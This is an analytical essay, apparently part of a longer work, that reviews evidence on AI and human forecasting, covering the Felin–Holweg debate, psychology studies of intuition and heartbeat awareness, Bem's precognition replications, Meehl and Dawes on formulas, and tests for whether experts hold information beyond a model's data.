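Rosco Hunter argued in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (April 2024), an early reply to Felin and Holweg, that a language model can take up a contrarian belief if asked. He asked one whether a table is conscious, and it answered no. When he told it that it was a creative scientist who liked to justify unexpected phenomena, it suggested that a table might have some rudimentary awareness. This shows that the model can produce unorthodox ideas, but not that it can tell good ones from bad.

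Hunter's other argument is better. An experiment is a sequence of actions, so a model that can learn which word should come next might also learn which action should come next. He agrees with Felin and Holweg that a system that can't act on the world can't discover anything new about it, but he sees this as a reason to give the system a laboratory.

Strategy scholars continued the disagreement in a debate, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). Felipe Csaszar replied that people also learn only from past experience. He thinks AI could find new ideas by searching enormous numbers of combinations, having several models challenge one another, or combining language models with other kinds of software. He also cites *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model higher, on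 average, than plans entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. The ratings are evidence that the model's plans were convincing, but not that the businesses would have succeeded.

In the same debate, Felin repeated a thought experiment about a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633. He says that if the model were asked about Galileo, it would call the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun delusional. He adds that researchers in Zurich have built models, called Ranke-4B, trained only on text written before a cutoff date between 1913 and 1946. Such models could test his claim, because we know which unpopular theories of the time were later confirmed. But they are small by current standards, and a person who had read the same texts as the model in the thought experiment and could do no experiments might also have sided against Galileo. A fair test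 would compare the models with people who had the same information, and would count the wrong theories each accepted as well as the right ones.

Laboratories provide more direct evidence. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a group of AI agents that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed a way to treat the disease, suggested drugs, analysed the results of experiments that people carried out, and proposed further experiments. One drug it suggested, ripasudil, which was already used for glaucoma, had the intended effect on cells in a dish. The same year, Google's AI co-scientist proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The explanation matched a result that a team at Imperial College London had obtained but not yet published, although the team's earlier papers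 contained strong hints.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't go beyond what people have already written, but they are much less dramatic than the Wright brothers' success. Neither hypothesis contradicted what most experts believed, people still did the laboratory work, and an effect on cells is a long way from a cure.

The most relevant evidence on forecasting comes from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which asked language models, managers and investors to predict how live Kickstarter fundraising campaigns would turn out. The models were markedly more accurate than either group of people, and they can't have memorised the results, because the campaigns hadn't finished. New ventures are the kind of case in which Felin and Holweg expect data-based prediction to do poorly. Many of the products were new, but Kickstarter's many earlier campaigns are good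 evidence of what its backers will pay for, and someone forecasting powered flight in 1900 had much less evidence to use.

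## Experiments on intuition and feeling in prediction

The canvasser's good feeling about her doorstep conversations can improve a machine's forecast only if feelings like hers are right more often than chance. Psychologists have tested this with methods such as raising people's trust in their feelings, asking them to justify their predictions, and measuring how well they sense their own heartbeat.

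### Trusting one's feelings

Pham, Lee and Stephen (2012), in *Feeling the Future*, report eight studies in which people who trusted their feelings predicted events better than people who didn't. In six of the studies, the researchers changed how much people trusted their feelings by asking one group to describe two occasions on which they had trusted a feeling and been right, and another group to describe ten. Most people can easily think of two, but they struggle to reach ten and conclude that their feelings aren't very reliable. Everyone then made a prediction in what looked like an unrelated task. In the other two studies (*American Idol* and the second weather study), the researchers asked people how much they trusted their feelings.

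These are the shares of people who predicted correctly in seven of the studies:

| Event | People in study | High trust | Low trust | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 Democratic presidential nominee | 229 | 72% | 64% | 50% |
| Box-office ranking of three new films | 171 | 48% | 24% | 17% |
| Winner of *American Idol* | 104 | 41% | 24% | 50% |
| College football final (people who knew the sport) | 306 | 57% | 47% | 50% |
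| Local weather in two days | 52 | 47% | 28% | 17% |
| Local weather in two days | 116 | 36% | 17% | 17% |
| Local weather in two days | 175 | 54% | 21% | 14% |

In the remaining study, 135 students predicted where the Dow Jones share index would close a week later. Those with high trust in their feelings were off by 480 points on average, and those with low trust by 655. The students had been given the previous day's closing level, and someone who repeated it as their prediction would probably have beaten both groups.

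The effect seemed to depend on knowledge. Trusting their feelings didn't help people who knew little about college football. In the last weather study, it helped people predict their local weather two days ahead, but not two weeks ahead, and it didn't help them predict the weather in Beijing or Melbourne. This fits the researchers' explanation that a feeling summarises a great deal that a person has learned, much of it without noticing.

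But the evidence is weaker than eight successes out of eight suggest. Several of the studies depend on a single outcome, so they can't separate skill from a leaning that happened to be right. The *American Idol* winner was a surprise, and even the high-trust group did worse than a coin toss. People who trust their feelings may have liked that singer more. The weather studies are less dependent on a single outcome because the participants lived in dozens of states, but people who tend to expect sunshine will still do well in a sunny week.

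The statistics are also fragile. A p value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Six of the eight main results had p values between about 0.03 and 0.07. Judging by the reported effects, each study had roughly a 60% chance of producing a result that clear. The chance of all eight doing so was less than 2%, so luck or flexibility in the analysis may have contributed.

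Two of the published p values are also hard to reproduce. In the smallest weather study, the percentages correspond to 16 correct answers out of 34 and 5 out of 18. A simple comparison gives a p value of about 0.18, but the paper reports a value below 0.02. For the Democratic nomination, the same comparison gives about 0.2 instead of the reported 0.07. The researchers may have adjusted for other factors. The largest difference, in the last weather study, holds up when recalculated.

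No independent laboratory appears to have published a direct replication. *Testing Intuition-Based and Prediction Market-Based Forecasting* is a related, preregistered study of financial predictions, meaning that the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Of the 17 intuitive predictions made with at least 60% confidence, 10 were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well 31% of the time.

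### Traders who can feel their heartbeat

Some researchers think the body contributes to good judgement. In a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task, players' skin shows signs of arousal when they are about to make a risky choice, and they can start making good choices before they can explain why.

In *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor* (2016), Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues tested how well 18 male hedge fund traders could sense their own heartbeats. The traders bought and sold futures contracts, usually holding them for seconds or minutes and never for more than a few hours. Each man sat still and counted his heartbeats without taking his pulse, while a sensor recorded the true number. The traders' average accuracy score was 78, compared with 67 for 48 other men of similar age.

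Traders who sensed their heartbeat more accurately also earned more. Among 16 traders, scores on the heartbeat test accounted for 27% of the variation in average daily profit. The researchers had left out a manager who didn't trade on his own account and a man who earned far more than everyone else. They could include the top earner when they ranked the traders by profit instead, and the figure was then 22%. The scores also accounted for 34% of the variation in how many years the men had been trading.

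With so few traders, the true relationship could be much weaker or stronger. The 27% figure is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.52, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.81. The traders also took a second test, in which they judged whether a series of tones was in time with their heartbeat. Scores on this test were unrelated to profits, years of trading, or even scores on the first test.

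The study can't show that sensing one's heartbeat causes good trading. Beginners scored about the same as the other men, while traders with more than eight years' experience averaged 85. The researchers suggest that the market drives out traders with poor gut feelings, but they tested each man only once, so they couldn't see whether low scorers left. Successful traders might also have had more time to get fit, which could make heartbeats easier to sense. Kandasamy and colleagues think this explanation is credible, but they found that heartbeat scores still predicted profits after they allowed for heart rate, heart-rate variability and body mass. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making*, a review, concedes that the correlation alone could have been a fluke, but finds the result credible because people who sense their heartbeat well tend to have a larger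 anterior insula, a brain region that other studies link to tracking financial risk.

Profit is also an imperfect measure of forecasting. If two traders have the same expectations about prices, the one who bets more when the odds are good will earn more. A better sense of his own body might help a trader stay calm or cut his losses without improving his forecasts.

### Does thinking make predictions worse?

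If feelings contain useful knowledge, analysis might make predictions worse. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a book on predicting college basketball, describes a test of this idea by Halberstadt and Levine (1999). People who considered themselves basketball experts predicted the eight games in one round of the US college tournament. One group listed three reasons for each prediction and got 65.2% of the games right. The other group followed their gut feelings, avoided analysis, and got 70.4% right.

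The experts predicted better by instinct than by reasoning. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a game out of eight. Predictions based on the betting market's point spreads were right 78.1% of the time, more often than either group's.

In the master's thesis *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts*, Langbehn (2023) tried to replicate the finding that gut feelings improve sports forecasts. None of the five experiments showed this advantage.

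Some other sports studies seem to support Halberstadt and Levine. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which students predicted the results of four football matches. Those who knew a lot about football were right about 60% of the time if they did a distracting memory task first, and 50% if they answered at once or thought for two minutes. But each student predicted only four matches, so the difference averages 0.4 matches per person.

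*Going with your Gut* (Singleton, Reade and Brown, 2019) followed 150 people who predicted the scores of all 380 English Premier League matches in a season. When participants changed a prediction before a match, they usually made it worse, and they tended to change the number of goals by too much. But in the Good Judgment Project, people who updated more often were more accurate. This may be because a political question can stay open for months while important news arrives, whereas there is often little new to learn in the last few days before a football match.

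The most informative study suggests that predicting details, rather than thinking itself, may make predictions worse. In *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, 10,895 people made over 400,000 predictions about 724 professional games. People who also had to predict details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, became worse at predicting which team would win. The researchers tested whether these people were thinking too hard and ruled it out. Kwanho Suk and colleagues also analysed 1.9 billion bets and found that people who bet on the exact score were worse at predicting whether a team would win, lose or draw, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better*.

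Halberstadt and Levine similarly suggested that listing reasons brings specific facts to mind, such as a player's recent injury, and that people then give too little weight to the base rate (here, how often each team wins). If so, the remedy is to look up the base rate first rather than to stop analysing.

### Careful thought in political forecasting

People who forecast world events do better if they think carefully. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* covers over 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events during the first two years of the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters who spent longer on a question tended to be more accurate. The researchers also tested cognitive control, the ability to reject an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In a standard puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought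 is that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

For example, one of the tournament's questions asked whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Someone who had read that most members were in favour might have felt that recognition was about to happen, but someone who knew more about the UN, or stopped to check, would have known that permanent members of the Security Council had many ways to delay a vote.

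These findings are partly correlational, since intelligent and careful people may also have better intuitions. But the researchers also trained randomly chosen people to compare an event with similar past ones, average several estimates, and watch out for wishful thinking, and this training improved accuracy. Intuition may still have contributed, because good forecasters were also better at spotting patterns, and a useful historical comparison may simply come to mind, though forecasters then had to check whether it fitted.

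The studies of feelings required much less thought. In the study of the Democratic nomination, both groups took about ten seconds to answer. At most, it shows that people predict better when they trust a feeling than when they spend ten seconds doubting it, which is little evidence of how feelings compare with an hour of research.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuitions of experienced professionals, tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that intuition is trustworthy under two conditions: the situation must be regular enough for some cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have practised enough to learn those cues, ideally with quick and clear feedback. They also agreed that feeling confident is poor evidence of being right.

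Firefighting often meets both conditions, because fires follow the same physics every time and a commander often learns within minutes whether he was right. In Klein's best-known example, a commander ordered his crew out of a house because the fire seemed too hot and too quiet. The floor then collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He couldn't say at the time what was wrong, but he had seen many house fires and knew how they usually behaved.

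Trading meets the second condition better than the first. Kahneman and Klein trusted a fire commander's intuition about a building more than a trader's about a share. This was because if public information showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. The traders in the heartbeat study were better placed than most investors because they could learn the result of a trade almost immediately.

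Suppose a trader has a feeling that is right 52% of the time. He needs to test it on about 4,900 trades to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss. If he makes 100 trades a day, this takes ten weeks, but a fund manager who makes 20 a year would need 245 years.

Geopolitics only partly meets the first condition, and it usually fails the second because forecasters get so little practice. People can also learn the wrong lessons from poor feedback. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* cites a study in which describing a choice in terms of gains or losses influenced intelligence analysts more than it did college students. The researchers suggested that the analysts' working environment had taught them bad habits. Superforecasters' lasting success shows that political events are regular enough for some kinds of skill to help, at least over a few months. But superforecasters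 had scored questions and regular results, which few diplomats or journalists get.

Intuition is therefore most reliable in familiar situations that repeat often. This contradicts the argument in the previous section that human judgement matters most for events without precedent. A fire commander who encounters a new building material may have a strong feeling about how it will burn, but he has had no chance to learn whether that feeling is accurate.

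### Can people sense the future itself?

All of this assumes that feelings come from past experience. But in 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments that seemed to show that people can be influenced by random events that haven't happened yet. If so, people would have a source of information that doesn't depend on past or present evidence, and the human-access claim would be correct in its most extreme form.

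In the first experiment, people saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the correct curtain at random after they guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time over 1,560 trials, a result that would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. With other pictures, they did no better than chance. In another experiment, people were better at remembering words that they would practise only after the memory test.

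Other researchers soon failed to replicate the memory result. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, made three preregistered attempts with 150 people in total and found no effect. Galak and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting the Past*, ran seven experiments with 3,289 people and also found none.

Bem's supporters reply that the evidence as a whole is positive. In *Feeling the future*, Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016) combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and found a small overall effect. But combining studies doesn't remove the bias that arises if researchers are more likely to publish successes, or try several analyses and report the best one.

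Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, designed a replication of the curtain experiment to prevent this. A panel agreed on the method beforehand, with 15 members who believed in Bem's interpretation and 14 who didn't. Ten laboratories tested 2,220 people, and their computers sent each result straight to a public archive so that nobody could leave out failed results. People guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, about what they would get by chance.

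Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, then used much the same method with 26,483 people. In their first study, people did slightly worse than chance, which nobody had predicted. They tested this in a second study of 127,000 trials and found the same effect (49.65%, p = 0.013). In a third study of 217,800 trials, the figure was 50.07% and the effect disappeared. They think the second result was probably a false positive. If a large, preregistered study can produce a false positive, so can the smaller studies of trust in feelings, which have p values near 0.05.

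Rabeyron (2020), in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, asks whether the ordinary scientific method is suited to studying psi. But a forecasting contest is also a controlled test with recorded answers, so an ability that disappears whenever someone checks it carefully wouldn't improve anyone's Brier score.

If Bem's effect were real, it would barely help a single forecaster but would be much more useful in a large group. Someone who could guess a coin toss correctly 53.1% of the time would lower her expected Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.249. But if 1,000 people had the same ability and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. A machine could also use this ability by asking them all and counting their answers.

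### What a machine could do with the same signals

If every positive result except Bem's is correct, people have feelings that reflect real patterns in sport, markets and the weather. Pham and colleagues describe the effect as "a more mundane projection of our tacitly learned past onto the future", and a machine can learn from the past too. Their weather studies included only people who hadn't recently checked the forecast. A feeling that it will rain in two days may beat a random guess, but a machine could read the official forecast.

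The first study supports the same point. The high-trust group's collective forecast of the Democratic nomination closely matched those of the main prediction markets, where prices reflect how likely bettors think each outcome is. This is impressive for people who answered in ten seconds, but a machine could have made a similar forecast by looking up the prices.

Machines can also measure bodily signals. In the heartbeat study, the sensor counted each man's heartbeats more accurately than he did. If a trader's skin or pulse reacts to a pattern in prices before he notices it, a machine could measure the reaction and learn how often it comes before a profitable trade. The machine would still depend on the trader's brain to detect the pattern, unless it could learn to find the pattern directly from the prices.

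Much like people, the machine would need regular patterns and many examples with known results. A fire commander could therefore keep an advantage, because he has felt the heat of hundreds of fires that nobody recorded. A diplomat who has lived through three coups has much less experience to draw on, and a machine can read about hundreds of coups. The human-access claim depends on people's feelings improving the forecast of a machine that already has the public evidence, and none of the experiments tested this.

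## Studies of experts against formulas

Psychologists have been comparing experts with formulas since before 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Most of these formulas are simple enough to work out by hand, so the results don't show how well a superintelligence would forecast. But some of the later studies do bear on whether human judgement sees what machines miss, because they test whether an expert knows anything useful that the formula leaves out.

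### Experts and formulas with the same evidence

Meehl wanted to know how best to combine evidence that has already been collected. Suppose a psychologist has a patient's test scores, medical history and interview ratings, and wants to predict whether he will return to hospital. She can make a clinical prediction by thinking the file over and reaching a judgement, or a statistical (or mechanical) prediction by putting the same information into a formula that always gives the same answer for the same facts.

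The few studies available in 1954 favoured formulas, and so did most of those that followed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a 1996 preface to his 1954 book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies and estimated that no more than 5% favoured clinical judgement. In many of the others, neither side was clearly ahead.

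If a formula is as accurate as a clinician, a busy hospital may decide to use the formula, but the clinician might still have something to add. Suppose each gets 70 cases out of 100 right. If they are right about the same 70, the hospital gains nothing by also asking the clinician. But if they are right about different cases, someone who knew when to trust each could do better than either.

Most of these comparisons also leave out the information that the human-access claim is about. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), found no study in which clinicians did better than formulas "when both are based on the same codable input variables". That comparison excludes anything a clinician noticed but nobody had coded, such as a tremor in the patient's voice. The results are strong evidence that people combine information badly,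 but much weaker evidence that they have no information to add.

### Crude formulas

Dawes showed that a formula doesn't have to be good to beat experts. In one example, he used data on 111 graduate students in the University of Oregon's psychology department, whom staff had rated a few years after admission. He tried to predict those ratings from each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of their previous college. He measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when predictions and outcomes have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together in an exact straight line.

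The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the later staff ratings. A formula with weights fitted to past students reached 0.38 when tested on other students. Putting the three facts on the same scale and adding them up gave 0.48.

This example is weaker evidence than it seems. Dawes could measure the committee's accuracy on only 23 students because the committee had changed its rating scale. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also rejected the applicants it liked least, so the results for accepted students couldn't show whether it was good at spotting hopeless candidates.

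But the same pattern appeared in other studies that Dawes and his colleague Corrigan collected. These are the correlations between predictions and outcomes:

| What people predicted | People | Formula copied from each person | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (predicted by Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
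| Illinois students' grades (predicted by Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Staff ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

For the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan decided only whether each fact should count for or against the outcome, and let a computer choose its weight at random. They did this 10,000 times for each study and averaged the results. In the ellipse study, the experimenters told people the right answer after every attempt. Their rule multiplied features of the ellipse, but a formula that only added them still reached 0.97.

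Equal weights work because the exact weights often matter very little. If one formula gives fact X twice the weight of an unrelated fact Y, and another does the reverse, their predictions still have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to fit them. Dawes recommends having at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact before relying on fitted weights.

The table fits this advice fairly well. The study of psychosis and neurosis had 861 patients and 11 test scores, and fitted weights clearly did best. The studies of Illinois grades had only 90 students and ten facts about each, and equal weights did slightly better than fitted ones. The influenza researchers relied on the same trade-off between bias and variance. This trade-off is a reason to use simple formulas when data are scarce, but not when a machine has a million cases to learn from.

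People still had to choose the facts. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated how severe each case was. The doctors recorded useful information but combined it badly. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did predict survival.

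Even the formulas that beat the experts left most of the variation unexplained. A university dean dismissed the gap between the formula's correlation of 0.4 and the committee's 0.2, telling Dawes that "Twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula explained 16% of the variation in ratings, compared with 4% for the committee. He also doubted that anybody could predict the other 84%, since it might depend on luck and on whom the students happened to work with. A machine could therefore predict careers better than every expert and still get many careers wrong.

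Some of Dawes's critics thought that experts might do better on outcomes further in the future. He agreed that such outcomes are harder to predict, but saw no reason why formulas should lose accuracy faster than people do. He argued this without much direct evidence, because the studies he had were mostly about short-term outcomes.

### Copying an expert

For the second column of numbers in the table, researchers ask a person to make predictions about many cases, then fit a formula to those predictions instead of to the outcomes. The formula contains no information about the outcomes, yet it usually predicts them better than the person does. In the study of psychosis and neurosis, this was true for 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists.

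The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist may give the same test scores more weight on Monday than on Friday, or judge a patient more harshly because the previous one was so healthy. The formula applies her usual weights to every patient.

We can write each of her predictions as the formula's prediction plus a remainder. If the remainder is pure noise, then

her accuracy = formula's accuracy × c,

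where accuracy means correlation with the outcome, and c is the correlation between her predictions and the formula's. The Illinois students averaged 0.33 and their formulas 0.50, so a c of about 0.66 would be enough to explain the gap.

But the remainder may also contain information. Suppose c is 0.66, the formula's accuracy is 0.50, and the remainder has a correlation of 0.10 with the outcome. Her accuracy is then 0.66 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 0.41, where 0.75 is √(1 − c²), the remainder's weight in her predictions on the same scale. This is still lower than the formula's accuracy. Combining the formula and the remainder with the best weights would give √(0.50² + 0.10²), or 0.51, slightly better than the formula alone. So a formula can beat the expert it copies even when she knows something the formula leaves out.

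Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby (1976) gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them to pick out the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 44.4 firms correctly on average, and formulas built to imitate them classified 43.3 correctly. Some of the ratios had a few extreme values, so Goldberg rescaled the ratios and reanalysed the data. He found that 72% of the formulas then beat the officers they imitated. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 48 firms correctly, and only nine officers did better. If Dawes chose that ratio after seeing the results, the comparison was unfair to the officers.

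In the table, formulas with random weights did about as well on average as those with weights copied from people, which suggests that the experts' own weights added little. The experts contributed by knowing which facts mattered and in which direction.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday night, but a friend knows that he broke his leg that morning. The friend should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in it, but she can tell without statistics that he is unlikely to go.

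People treat too many cases as exceptions like the broken leg. Suppose the friend makes predictions for 1,000 professors, ten of whom have broken a leg and will stay at home. Of the other 990, 99 will stay at home for ordinary reasons. If she followed the formula and predicted that everyone would go to the cinema, she would make 109 mistakes. Instead, she overrules it for the ten with broken legs and for 40 others who have a cold or looked tired at lunch, though these things make no difference to whether they go. Of those 40, 36 go anyway. She has corrected ten mistakes on the broken legs and four by luck, but added 36 new ones, for a total of 131.

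If the expert had overruled the formula only for the broken legs, she would have made 99 mistakes. So besides having real private information about some cases, she has to recognise the cases where she has none.

### When companies overrule their software

Businesses that forecast sales have unintentionally run a large-scale test of whether people can improve on a formula. Their software predicts demand from past sales, and staff can change the figure if they know of something that past sales don't reflect, such as a promotion next month. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes over 60,000 such forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a maker of cleaning products, and a subsidiary of an American drug company.

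Staff changed 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at the food company. The drug company held 17 meetings a month to review them, which took about 80 hours of staff time. Fildes and Goodwin thought people often made tiny changes just to show that they were doing their jobs. A consultant told them that people at these meetings change fewer of the later forecasts because they get tired.

Outside the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) report in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* that larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts worse. The likely reason is that a manager can add 2% to a forecast without good evidence, but doubles it only when she has good information, such as a large order from a new customer, because she will have to explain herself if she is wrong.

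Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it. More than a third of the increases outside the retailer were in the wrong direction, for example when the software predicts sales of 600, someone raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, especially among sales and marketing staff. They calculate that if the companies had allowed only reductions, human changes would have cut the average error by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

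That figure probably exaggerates what such a ban would achieve. Fildes and Goodwin calculated it after seeing the results, and percentage errors can be much larger for forecasts that are too high than for those that are too low. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast of zero is wrong by 100%, but a forecast of 500 is wrong by 400%. Still, the staff clearly had useful information and wasted much of it by changing too many forecasts.

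When the retailer's staff raised forecasts, the average error went from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock the shops would need to avoid running out, which is more than the most likely sales. A change to a machine's forecast may therefore reflect what someone wants to avoid as well as what they expect.

Nearly all the information that helped these staff could have been entered into a computer. For example, a promotion has a date, a discount and a list of products, and Fildes and Goodwin recommend keeping records of past promotions so that staff can see what similar ones achieved. In their survey of 149 forecasters, mostly American, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for changes, but none of the four companies they visited did so effectively.

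### A test for private information

None of these comparisons directly measures whether an expert knows something that the machine doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that does. Let Y be the outcome, X the information available to the model, and H the human forecast. If the person has nothing to add, then once we know X, learning H should tell us nothing more about Y:

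P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X).

If the outcome (Y) and a person's judgement (H) are not independent given the data available to a model (X), her judgement contains information about the outcome that no model, however capable, could get from X alone. This can be true even if she is less accurate than the model.

Alur and colleagues show why with a simple model in which the outcome is the sum of two unrelated influences and some noise:

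Y = X + U + noise.

The machine is given only X, and predicts Y as well as anyone can from X. The expert sees both X and U, but she notices only whether each is positive or negative, and her predictions also include some random error. The machine can be far more accurate than she is because it uses the exact value of X. But she also knows the sign of U, and the machine has no access to U.

The test works like this:

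1. Pair up cases in which X is the same, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. Score the human forecasts against the outcomes.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, and if it lands heads, swap the two human forecasts.
4. Score the forecasts again.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times, and count how often the swapped forecasts do at least as well as the originals.

If the person knew nothing beyond X, she had no reason to forecast differently for the two cases in a pair, so swapping the two forecasts shouldn't usually make them worse. If it almost always does, she must have known something more about the individual cases.

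Suppose a model uses the size of a government's majority, economic growth, and the government's time in office to predict whether it will fall within a year. A diplomat makes her own predictions for 40 governments, which form 20 pairs in which both governments have the same inputs. In 12 pairs both governments survived, but she expected all 24 to fall. In each of the other eight pairs, one government fell and one survived. She expected exactly one to fall in each of these pairs, and she picked the right one in seven.

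Swapping changes nothing in the 12 pairs where she made the same prediction twice. In seven of the other eight pairs, it turns two correct predictions into two mistakes, and in the eighth it does the reverse. If she knew nothing beyond the three inputs, she would have an even chance of getting each of these eight pairs right, and she would get seven or more right only about 3.5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that she knew something more.

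Yet she was right about only 14 of the 40 governments. Someone who predicted that all 40 would survive would have been right about 32. She would look useless in a contest, but the pairs show that it might be worth asking her which of two similar governments is in more trouble.

The method also works with probabilities. If she gives a 60% chance of falling to a government that falls and a 40% chance to one that survives, her average Brier score is 0.16. Swapping the two probabilities raises it to 0.36.

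### Doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel between 2014 and 2018. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and fainting. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

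The doctors were very cautious, admitting 86% of the patients although only about 42% had one of these outcomes. They admitted 99% of the patients who did, but only 55% of their decisions were right. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have admitted 98% of those patients and been right 60% of the time. On these figures, a hospital might reasonably have replaced the doctors' decisions with the rule.

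But the doctors did know something the score left out. The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients did not change the number of mistakes, usually because doctors had admitted both patients or because both had the same outcome. Swapping added mistakes in 42 pairs and reduced them in two. If the doctors had no extra information, a split this strongly in their favour would happen by chance less than once in ten billion tries.

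Admission might help to cause the outcome it was supposed to predict, which could explain part of this result without private information. An admitted patient can have urgent treatment straight away, but one sent home can have it only if he returns. Alur and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem here, because a specialist usually decides on treatment after the emergency doctor has admitted the patient, and because they counted patients who came back. They accept that their test doesn't generally allow for decisions that affect the outcome.

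The doctors' information also may not have been tacit. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score's nine facts don't include them, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have no record of taking them. An emergency doctor can ask him, and so can a machine set up to talk to patients. Researchers could check this explanation by adding blood thinners to X and running the test again. If the doctors' advantage disappeared, it would have come from a fact that anyone could record.

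Adding facts makes the test harder to run, though. Many patients matched exactly on nine simple facts, but no two would match on every test result and every line of a doctor's notes. The test can use patients who are merely similar, but doctors might then be responding to small differences between them that are part of X and available to the machine. For cases like this, Alur and colleagues suggest training one model on X and another on both X and H, then checking which predicts new cases better.

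Another way round the problem is to use the model's own prediction as X and pair cases to which it assigns the same probability. This is practical even for a model that uses thousands of articles, and researchers could apply it to forecasting contests. But it shows only whether people improve on that model. They might not improve on a better model given the same articles.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) gives a test for whether an expert's prediction contains a signal that no model in a given class can extract from the data. If the class includes every possible model, an expert who passes the test must have information that isn't in the data. If it includes only models that people can build today, she may just be making better use of the same data. A superintelligence would remove an advantage that came from better use of the data, but not one that came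 from extra information, unless it also got that information.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) developed a method that finds groups of cases the available models can't tell apart, then uses people's judgement to distinguish them. They found that algorithms were often more accurate than people on average, but that people could still improve predictions for some kinds of case. The method can identify these cases in advance, so a hospital would know when to listen to its doctors and when to follow the model.

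### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail decisions are a harder test, because judges often face pressures that have little to do with prediction. In the United States, a judge may decide whether a person charged with a crime waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts use an algorithm to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released, but judges can overrule it.

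In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to compare judges' decisions about releasing defendants with a model's. They estimated that following the model's predictions would reduce crime without jailing more people. This is evidence that judges often rank defendants' risk badly, but it doesn't show what happens when judges see the model's advice and choose to ignore it.

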